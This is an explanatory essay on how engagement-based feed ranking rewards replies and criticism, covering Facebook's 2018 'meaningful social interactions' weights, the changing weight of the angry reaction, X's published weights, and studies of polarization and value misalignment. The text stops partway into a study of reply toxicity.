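# Engagement-based ranking and how online communities can reward useful criticism

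## How ranking rewards approval and criticism

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a particular user will react to them, for instance by liking, replying, sharing or watching. Most large social platforms order their main feeds this way. Many discussion forums instead let readers vote posts up or down, and the votes help decide which posts appear at the top. Platforms and forums rank posts because people post far more than anyone can read. By 2016, before Instagram began ranking, its users were missing about 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to company figures cited in Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

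The older, time-ordered feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Instagram and Twitter both moved away from it in 2016, and they had a commercial reason to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that several of those platforms had kept some users on a roughly time-ordered feed for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often.

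Ranking determines which authors find an audience, and so it affects what is worth writing. A scheme that adds up reactions may count both approval and criticism in a post's favor.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

No platform can score every post for every user, so platforms rank posts in stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single reply through the code that X (formerly Twitter) has published. The software first gathers candidates, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers whose posts match the viewer's interests. It removes duplicates, stale posts and posts the viewer has already seen. It then attaches information about the author and the viewer to each remaining post, and a machine-learning model uses this information to estimate the probability that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, repost it or respond in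 other ways. A weighted sum of those probabilities gives the base score. The software then adjusts the scores (a reply from a stranger loses part of its score), applies optional filters for spam or gore, and inserts advertisements and suggested accounts among the ranked posts. Meta describes Facebook's Feed in much the same order, with an extra step that keeps one group or page from filling several places in a row.

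The model estimates these probabilities mostly from past behaviour. As Narayanan puts it, it estimates how people like this user reacted to posts like this one, and it treats two people as alike largely because they have reacted to the same things before. Its predictions are poor for any one person, as users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them. They are still good enough across millions of people to find the posts that many will engage with.

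The general formula is short. Write $p_k(u,i)$ for the predicted probability that user $u$ will react to post $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ for the weight, the number by which the platform multiplies that probability. The score is

$$S(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

or, in words, the sum over possible reactions of weight times predicted probability. (For video, a platform may use expected watch time in place of a probability.) Some invented numbers show what the weights do.

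| Reaction | Weight | Chance for a gardening tip | Chance for a jibe at a rival town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 8 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Share | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Score | | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The jibe scores much higher, although the tip is more likely to earn a like or a share. If the reply weight is cut from 8 to 1, the tip scores higher, at 0.19 to the jibe's 0.13. The two scores are equal at a reply weight of 2.2. The posts, their readers and the prediction model stay the same throughout. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) relies on the same separation between the scoring rule and the other components in its simulation of X, varying the first and holding the rest fixed.

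Only the ratios between weights affect this order, since doubling every weight doubles every score. Weights can also be negative, so that a predicted click on "not interested" lowers a post's score. In a separate Knight First Amendment Institute post on Twitter's code, Narayanan warns that doubling a post's score may bring less than twice the reach, or much more than twice, because each showing produces new reactions that feed later predictions.

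Platforms have a defensible reason to put a high weight on replies, because the platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had generally found that effortful reactions, such as a long comment, are better predictors of whether a user will return than effortless ones. But the staff also described the choice of weights as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Testing many combinations takes large, slow experiments, and inferring the best weights from ordinary usage data introduces bias from unmeasured differences between users. Platforms also seldom disclose their weights. X published a set in 2023, but its later code release omits the working values, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish which reactions the system predicts but not which of them it rewards.

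Much of the research on ranking concerns amplification, or how much more often a ranked feed shows a kind of post than a stated baseline does. The baseline is usually a time-ordered feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a time-ordered feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared ranked and time-ordered feeds for the same person. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) instead used the feeds of politically balanced test accounts as its baseline. If an author appears 5 times per 1,000 posts for left-leaning test accounts and twice for balanced ones, that study's measure adds one to each count before dividing, which gives 6/3, or 100% amplification. The same author could still appear no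 more often than in a time-ordered feed, so saying that a platform "amplifies" someone means very little without a stated baseline. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, find the word ambiguous and prefer to discuss the allocation of attention.

Milli and colleagues point out that even the time-ordered baseline accounts only for whom a person chose to follow, not for which of those people's posts the person would have picked. A ranked feed with more emotional posts than the time-ordered one might be exploiting a reflex, or it might be giving people what they would have chosen anyway.

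### What authors get out of it

An author can gain visibility, social feedback and money from a post, and the three don't always arrive together.

Ranking directly rewards authors with visibility, but does so unevenly. Narayanan gives the example of two posts by one author, the first 10% more engaging than the second. Because early reactions raise later predictions, the gap compounds, and the first post may end up with a hundred times the reach. Authors also receive social feedback, such as likes, votes and reputation points. Much of it consists of endorsing interactions, which express approval and, because other users can often see them, work as a kind of public standing. Authors may also earn money from a share of advertising revenue, from subscriptions, or from customers who found them through a post. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that attention can turn into money and power, which is why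 news outlets and politicians compete for it too.

A post that draws two hundred insults is miserable for its author, but it may also be widely seen, which earns the author more money if the platform pays by the view. Someone who spends twenty minutes writing a careful correction may get only a handful of likes, while the reply helps the post it corrects because engagement-based ranking favors posts that draw replies. On forums with voting, by contrast, a down-vote generally counts against the post and often reduces its author's points as well.

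### Five kinds of criticism and one reply count

A critical interaction is a reaction that disputes, corrects or marks down a post, whether usefully or with hostility. There are at least five forms. A hostile reply attacks the author or the author's group. A factual correction challenges a particular claim as wrong and, at its best, gives the right figure or a source. A reasoned objection may accept the facts but dispute what follows from them. A down-vote marks a post down without giving a reason. A report flags a post to the platform as breaking its rules.

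Platforms treat down-votes and reports differently. Cunningham and colleagues count down-votes as engagement, alongside likes and clicks, but count reports as user controls, the settings people use to manage what they see. They add that filing a report does not necessarily change what that person sees later. Explicit disapproval is also rare. In a 2022 Facebook analysis they cite, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Most objections therefore probably reach a ranking system as comments, mixed in with every other kind of comment.

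In an invented thread, Mara posts that her town's tap water is unsafe because a council report found lead at 12 micrograms per litre, above the limit of 10. One person calls her an idiot. Another says that page four of the report gives the figure as 1.2, and that she dropped the decimal point. A third says that a single sample from one old school could not describe the whole town's water, whatever the figure. A fourth thanks her and mentions having bought a filter.

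The reply count is four. It would also be four if all the replies were insults, or if all of them were thanks. For someone deciding whether to drink the water, the second reply is worth more than the rest of the thread, the original post included. In the score it is one reply, and its effect is to help carry the mistaken figure to more people. Some of them will see the correction underneath and some will scroll past. Meta lists among its predictions how likely a user is to comment, and that wording covers the insult, the correction and the thank-you alike. (Meta also predicts whether users would call a post worth their time, so the comment prediction does not act alone.)

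Software that reads the replies can do better than a count. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reordered feeds with classifiers, which are programs that label text. Some were trained to pick out reasoning and curiosity, and others insult and moral outrage. Such a tool could probably separate the first reply to Mara from the third. It would have more trouble with the second, because a courteous correction reads the same whether its number is true or false, so someone has to check the number against page four of the report.

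### When the measure becomes the target

Platforms count reactions as a proxy for value. Narayanan explains that nobody can measure how showing a user one post affects their satisfaction months later, whereas platforms can record a click or a reply immediately. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law takes its name from a remark on monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975.

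A measure used as a target can fail to different degrees. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy, $G = M + \xi$, and considers only cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average value of $G$ may keep rising too, so the measure remains useful. In the strong form of the law, the average value of $G$ instead falls towards its minimum. If the measure is a post's reply count, the remaining posts could get better or worse as the threshold rises from ten replies to a hundred to ten thousand.

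Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis in which surveyed users were less likely to rate the posts with the highest reach, especially the top one or two percent, as "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to rate them as bad for it. Reach depends on more than engagement, so this finding fits the theory only loosely. They also warn that the way a feed selects posts can make engagement and quality look opposed even if they are unrelated in the full pool. If a feed admits any post that scores high on either one, every admitted post that scores low on one must score high on the other. Their workshop participants still judged that a real negative relationship often exists, and thought it was stronger for political and health content.

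*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which fits reply counts well. Regressional failure is the mildest. Replies are an imperfect measure of value, so selecting the posts with the most replies also selects for whatever else produces replies. Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary posts breaks down for extraordinary ones. For example, ten replies suggest an interesting question, but ten thousand suggest a fight. Causal failure occurs when someone raises the count without raising the value it stood for, such as by ending every post with "Thoughts?". Adversarial failure occurs when people set out to exploit the measure.

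These mechanisms cause several recurring problems on social platforms and forums. A ranked feed amplifies hostility by showing more anger and contempt than the baseline would. What users say they want to see, their stated preference, can also differ from what their clicks suggest. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Forums that display vote totals are vulnerable to herding, in which readers copy the votes they can see, giving the first few voters too much influence over the result.

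Users also game the ranking, both with reply bait, which is a post written to draw replies because replies raise its score, and with criticism. Cunningham and colleagues report that users strategically file reports and block accounts to push down content they oppose, sometimes in coordinated groups. Platforms have responded by capping the influence of such signals and by scoring how far to trust the people who send them. The easy remedy for Mara's thread, a large negative weight on every sign of disapproval, would give any organized group a way to bury an accurate post.

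### Polarization and bridging

Studies of ranking often judge it by its effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Affective polarization is separate from disagreement over policy. Stray and colleagues say that disagreement is a normal part of democracy and need not do harm, but that it becomes a problem when it turns into loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other.

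The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that rates warmth towards a person or group from 0 to 100 degrees. In the American National Election Studies wording, quoted in Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?*, 50 means neither warm nor cold. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports that the gap between the average American partisan's ratings of the two parties grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020, mostly through growing dislike of the other party. It found that a switch to online interviews inflated the rise somewhat, but that most of it is real. The gap grew by an average of about 0.7 degrees a year, so a change of one or two degrees in an experiment equals roughly one and a half to three years of that growth.

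Bridging means favouring content valued by people who usually disagree, or content with features thought to win that shared approval, such as curiosity about the other side. Ovadya and Thorburn define its aim as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, and say explicitly that it should leave room for conflict. *Birdwatch* (2022) applies the idea to notes that Twitter users attach to misleading posts, using an algorithm that looks for agreement across opposing viewpoints. In Mara's town, bridging would mean checking whether people who distrust the council and people who defend it had both found the decimal-point correction helpful.

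## How Facebook rewarded comments and angry reactions

Facebook gave comments a high weight in 2018. The public knows an unusual amount about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed a large set of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and journalists obtained copies. The documents come from employees who often disagreed with one another, so they are better evidence of what staff measured and argued about than of what the company as a whole believed.

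### The points behind "meaningful social interactions"

On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that its main feed, News Feed, would favor "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote that the ranking would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, such as a friend's request for advice or a news article that started a lot of discussion. Public pages would lose reach, and Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people interact (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but presented this as worthwhile for the sake of their well-being.

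The company also worried about its business because comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017 and people were writing fewer posts of their own. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report from internal memos that the company feared users might eventually leave. After the change, comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

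Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, written for CNN in October 2021, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who was reacting than about how. Staff also looked at experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind. A comment's points therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting. This was the scale for the first half of 2018:

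| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30.) A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words). Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A stranger's significant comment was therefore worth 9 points. Facebook used the scale to measure how much meaningful interaction the feed produced and tuned the ranking to produce more.

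### Why comments favored divisive posts

The points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly, useful or abusive. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many commenters criticized BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. If every comment was significant and came from a stranger, the comments alone were worth 144,000 points. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting attention.

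The five-token rule probably made this worse. It was meant to screen out empty comments, but it also favored objections, because praise can be very brief while an objection usually has to say what is wrong. "Congratulations to you both" is one word too short to qualify, while "That's not what the report says" is long enough. People are also more likely to answer an insult than a thank-you. Ten significant comments in a quarrel between two strangers would add 90 points, as much as 90 likes at full value.

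In a November 2018 memo described by Metz, a Facebook employee found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and then found the same pattern among 13 other popular publishers and sites. This gives some support to the idea that hostility increased clicks, but it is only a correlation, since an upsetting story could draw both the clicks and the comments.

Reshares added to the problem. The ranking included a prediction that staff called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. Company researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, Hagey and Horwitz report. Many people at the far end of such a chain have no connection to the original author, so a measure meant to bring friends together was rewarding posts for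 spreading well beyond the author's friends.

*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) studied 6,081,134 Facebook posts by 97 media organizations in six countries and found that negative posts drew less engagement than the rest. The posts date from January 2020 to April 2024, mostly after Facebook had begun to weaken these incentives. Negative posts are also not necessarily divisive, since a report of a flood is bad news but gives people little to fight about. Still, the finding counts against any simple claim that Facebook users reward bad news.

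### What publishers and parties said they did

Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But he was complaining about the posts that did well for his company, which makes him more believable than a publisher who only wanted its traffic back. A team of Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo on the change's unhealthy effects on politics and news.

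In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that political parties they had heard from on a trip to the European Union gave a similar account. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly blamed the ranking change. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid making them but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

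The parties were describing their own conduct and might have found it convenient to blame Facebook for a nasty campaign, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. But they were admitting to something unflattering, and a publisher in a different business and country described the same incentive. Outside data are less helpful. Nieman Lab reported in 2019 on figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, which showed that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab noted that this content might have risen even without the ranking.

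### The angry reaction, from five likes to none

Facebook had introduced love, haha, wow, sad and angry emoji reactions alongside the like. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced their weights through the leaked documents in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji as five likes, reasoning that choosing one took an extra step and showed stronger feeling. The company said publicly at the time that it weighted them only "a little more than likes".

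Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry reaction when they disliked something. Users who followed this advice made Facebook show similar posts more often.

| Period | Angry, in likes | Love and sad, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018, after the first cut | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The last date is slightly uncertain. Metz describes an internal post from September 15, 2020 that scheduled the cut to zero for around October 1. She also found that staff had asked the communications team whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", so public relations as well as research influenced the final figure.

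The cut came long after the first warnings. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. Some employees had principled doubts about penalizing anger, and one pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

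In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger, though the documents don't establish what effect it had. Demotion in general had a serious flaw, because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and cutting such a score in half still left the post at the top of the feed.

After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these drops were. Some of the improvement might have come from other changes to the weights in the same revision. For example, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes. The documents that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in Gizmodo's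 *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* also include a test of reducing the effect of angry reactions. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), by Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews these documents and reports that reducing that effect lowered both misinformation and graphic content.

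Critics thought the Post had overemphasized anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that every emoji had received the same fivefold weight and that people used "love" far more often. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* proposed a headline about the unintended consequences of new emoji in general. The usage figures partly support these critics. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at five points each, anger contributed about 2.1 billion points and love 55 billion.

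But a ranking compares posts with each other, and the angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts. In 2017, a post with 300 of them would have earned 1,500 points, more than a post with 1,000 likes, but by late 2020 angry reactions earned a post no points.

### Taking comments and reshares out of the formula

Staff also tried giving less weight to downstream MSI when ranking posts about health and "civic" posts, Facebook's term for political content. In early tests, this helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

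A remedy limited to certain topics also relies on software to recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for a one-month test in countries at risk of violence, explains that the civic classifier missed much of the relevant content in many of those countries. The team therefore wanted to test removing the downstream prediction from posts on all topics. It planned to compare this with two other changes that also didn't require anyone to judge individual posts: slowing down fast-moving reshares and demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares.

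Facebook later removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of political posts. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, citing a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, write that the change reduced visits to the platform by 0.18% and angry reactions by more than half. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined.

That is a large benefit for a tiny loss of use, but some of it may reflect people seeing fewer political posts. In July 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it had put less emphasis on comments and shares worldwide, and called this "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content" in people's feeds (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). People can't react angrily to posts they never see, so the drop in anger doesn't show that the remaining political posts were any better.

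In a separate test, researchers chose vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement for more than 6,000 users in four countries. MPR News' *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users* (2021) reports that these users saw nearly 12% less content with debunked claims and 8% more from authoritative health organizations. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the researchers both added a measure of trust and removed engagement, and removing engagement alone might have achieved much less.

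Facebook got worse results when it demoted political content outright. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board told staff to push posts on "sensitive" topics as far down the feed as possible. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that views of news publishers Facebook considered high quality then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and Facebook backed away from the most aggressive version. Changing the signals seems to have been the better approach, but it also hurts useful criticism, because a political post that draws careful corrections loses the same credit for its comments as one that starts a fight.

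### Facebook's reply

In a statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook said it had wanted to encourage conversations "between family and friends" and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. A spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 change was no "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted toward ranking. The company has also said that its software can consider more than 10,000 signals, of which reactions are only a few. The change did have benefits. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful.

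Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from the fall of 2021, argues that American polarization began rising decades before social media and that polarization has fallen in several countries where social media use is high. It adds that polarizing content also spreads on WhatsApp and iMessage, which have no ranking. But it concedes that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

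Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that Facebook's ranking gave publishers and politicians a reason to be more divisive. They don't claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. In their view, the results reach even people who never open Facebook, through the news they read and the politicians they hear. They therefore doubt that short experiments on individual users, such as those around the 2020 US election, can capture the full effect. That seems right, but it makes their claim hard to test, because nobody can easily find a comparison group unaffected by the incentive.

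### What the feed uses now

Meta has more than 100 prediction models for Feed. One of those it uses most predicts how many further comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. This prediction closely resembles the old downstream measure. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that a lightweight model narrows the candidates to about 500 posts before scoring. Both descriptions concern posts from friends, pages and groups that users have chosen to follow, and neither gives any weights.

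It is unclear how much of the special treatment of political posts remains. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) refers to another change after the 2024 election, so the 2022 statement may be out of date.

The angry reaction now has the opposite effect from the one it had in 2017. If Meta predicts that a user will click "angry" on a post, it reduces the post's distribution, as it does when it predicts that the user will hide or report the post. This suits readers who are angry at the author. But a reader may also click "angry" on a careful article about a poisoned river because they are angry at the polluter, and Meta reduces the article's distribution if it predicts that reaction.

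## How X came to reward angry replies

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published ranking weights that counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. Facebook had already cut the credit that political posts earned from comments. Twitter, which became X that July, has since lowered the 27-to-1 figure and tried in several ways to stop its feed from rewarding quarrels.

### The weights of 2023 and 2026

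Twitter changed the weights often, so it stored them apart from its code and had to publish them separately. Narayanan wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published such a formula before. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the main weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then answers. The last weight rewarded authors as much for trading insults with their readers as for talking with them.

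The early accounts differ on how much weight a reply carried. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, twice as many as the other list implies. Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

X's later code left the working values out. X published them again on August 13, 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The fullest list comes from a marketing agency, Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*. These are the weights that matter most here:

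| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Reply, or repost with a comment | 5 | 10 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
| Blocking the author | -31.2 | -62.4 |
| "Not interested" | -43.2 | -86.4 |
| Muting the author | -58.8 | -117.6 |
| Reporting the post | -234 | -468 |

So the reply weight had fallen from 27 to 10 times the like weight, and the agency's list has no entry for a reply that the author answers. It does include a small weight, 0.004 per predicted second, for the time a viewer spends looking at a post. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such a weight, because people stare at some posts they would never choose to like or share.

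*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that the weights in the last column multiply predictions about how one particular viewer will react to a post. The formula never counts the reactions a post has already received, so many people were wrong when they divided 234 by 0.5 after the release and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model gives a viewer a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, about as much as it would gain from a 5% chance of a like.

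According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how common each reaction is. People copy links and file reports very rarely, so those predictions need large weights to affect the ranking. The weight of 20 for a copied link therefore doesn't mean that X considers it forty times as valuable as a like.

A thousand angry replies under a post also add nothing to this sum directly. They affect it indirectly, because the model learns from them what makes people reply. If a user often argues with a certain kind of post, the model will predict a higher chance that they reply to the next one.

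### Two posts under the August weights

Suppose that the model is scoring two posts for a woman who cycles to work. Post A announces that a footpath has reopened, and Post B calls cyclists a menace. She has a 10% chance of liking A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For B the chances are 2% and 3%. With the August 2026 weights,

$$S_A = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.10$$

$$S_B = 0.5 \times 0.02 + 5 \times 0.03 = 0.16$$

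B ranks higher, although she is five times as likely to like A. With the 2023 weights, A would have scored about 0.19 and B about 0.42, so the lower reply weight has narrowed the gap without reversing it. The reply weight would have to fall below 2 for A to rank higher.

Now suppose she also has a 0.2% chance of clicking "not interested" on B. That lowers B's score by 0.086 points to about 0.07, below A's. The two posts would tie if the chance were about 0.14%. The order of her feed therefore depends on how well the model predicts a click she almost never makes. If she clicks "not interested" on posts that annoy her, the feed will probably show her fewer of them, but if she replies to them, it will show her more.

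X then multiplies the total by 0.75 for replies, reposts and any post from an account the viewer doesn't follow. This would reduce B to 0.12 if the viewer didn't follow its author, still ahead of A. If several posts from one thread reach the final stage, X keeps only the one with the highest score. A careful correction is usually a reply, so it loses 25% of its score and may then have to compete with the post it corrects.

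### Replies and the values people hold

People might still want a feed full of posts that draw replies. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by comparing the ranked feed with what users said they valued. They recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that collected the posts from their ranked For You feed and their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human ratings then labeled the values each post expressed.

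The analysis used only posts from followed accounts. For each of 19 values, Epstein and colleagues estimated whether expressing it made a post more or less likely to reach the For You feed. They then ranked the values on that measure and compared the result with each participant's own ranking. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if they match exactly and -1 if one is the reverse of the other.

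People had chosen to follow accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The ranking then worked against that choice. The correlation between people's values and the values that the ranking amplified was -0.150 overall. The figures by party, along with those for the participants' own reactions, were:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
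|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranking amplified | -0.229 | -0.041 |
| The same, in a preregistered replication | -0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | -0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are modest, and the one for Republicans changed sign in the replication, so the safest reading is that the ranking went against Democrats' values and was roughly neutral for Republicans. Participants noticed the party difference but thought the feed suited them better than it did.

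The bottom three rows suggest why. People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies had almost no connection to their values, and among Democrats the connection was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions in the data, but X gave them a high weight. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the model learns this pattern, and the feed shows them more such posts. Stanford HAI, a university institute that partly funded the study, goes further in its account, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that, since likes and reposts, which made up the other 93% of reactions, followed people's values fairly well.

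The loop is plausible, but the study is observational and didn't test it. The personal data cover 961 reactions by 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those reactions, it amounts to about 65 replies across both parties, which is very few for comparing Democrats with Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that X might carry more right-wing content, or that supporters of the two parties might react differently to posts they dislike, but said he didn't want to speculate (404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026)).

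Other results fit the first explanation. The study's ranking favored posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, summarized by Nature Asia (2026), also found that X's ranked feed showed more conservative posts. If conservative posts do well with everyone, Democrats will get feeds that match them less well even if they never argue with anyone.

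The wider finding, that the feed differs from what people say they want, has stronger support because Milli and colleagues asked users directly and found something similar for political posts.

### What automated accounts saw

An audit with artificial users gives another reason to doubt that people's own replies explain everything. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, the day of the presidential election, to November 28. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account using one of 14 personas that combined a political outlook with an age, a place and other traits drawn from census and survey data. The model chose whom each account would follow, then browsed eight times a day, four times in each feed. For each post, it decided whether to like it, follow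 its author, read the replies or move on.

The accounts received more than 200,000 posts. In the time-ordered Following feed, 3.9% of posts were toxic, meaning that a standard classifier rated them as abusive. The share was 39.2% higher in the For You feed, at about 5.4%. Polarizing posts, which set social groups against each other in moral terms, made up 14% of the Following feed, and their share was 32.3% higher in For You. The share of right-leaning content was 23.3% higher in For You, while the share of left-leaning content showed no clear difference.

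The average for toxic posts combines very different results for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. The For You feed amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts. For right-leaning accounts, the estimate was -4.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This looks like the party gap that Epstein and colleagues found, but none of these accounts could write a reply, so something other than their own angry answers must have brought them the extra toxicity. The ranking model may have grouped each account with human users who liked and followed the same things, and who did argue. In that case, someone who never replies could still be shown provocative posts because similar users reply to such posts. Another possibility is that the For You feed drew on more toxic material, since it includes strangers' posts and the Following feed does not.

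The audit has its own weaknesses, since GPT-4o may not react as a person would, the accounts were all new, and the month was unusually political. But a fixed persona rules out one common problem with studies of real users, whose apparent politics may partly result from what the feed has shown them.

### Who argues with whom

If the gap exists because Democrats like confronting opponents, they should reply to opponents unusually often. In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) examined 261,501 political posts from the 2024 campaign and 2,415,781 direct replies to them. They used a language model to label the party leaning of posts and repliers, and a separate tool to score toxicity from 0 to 1.

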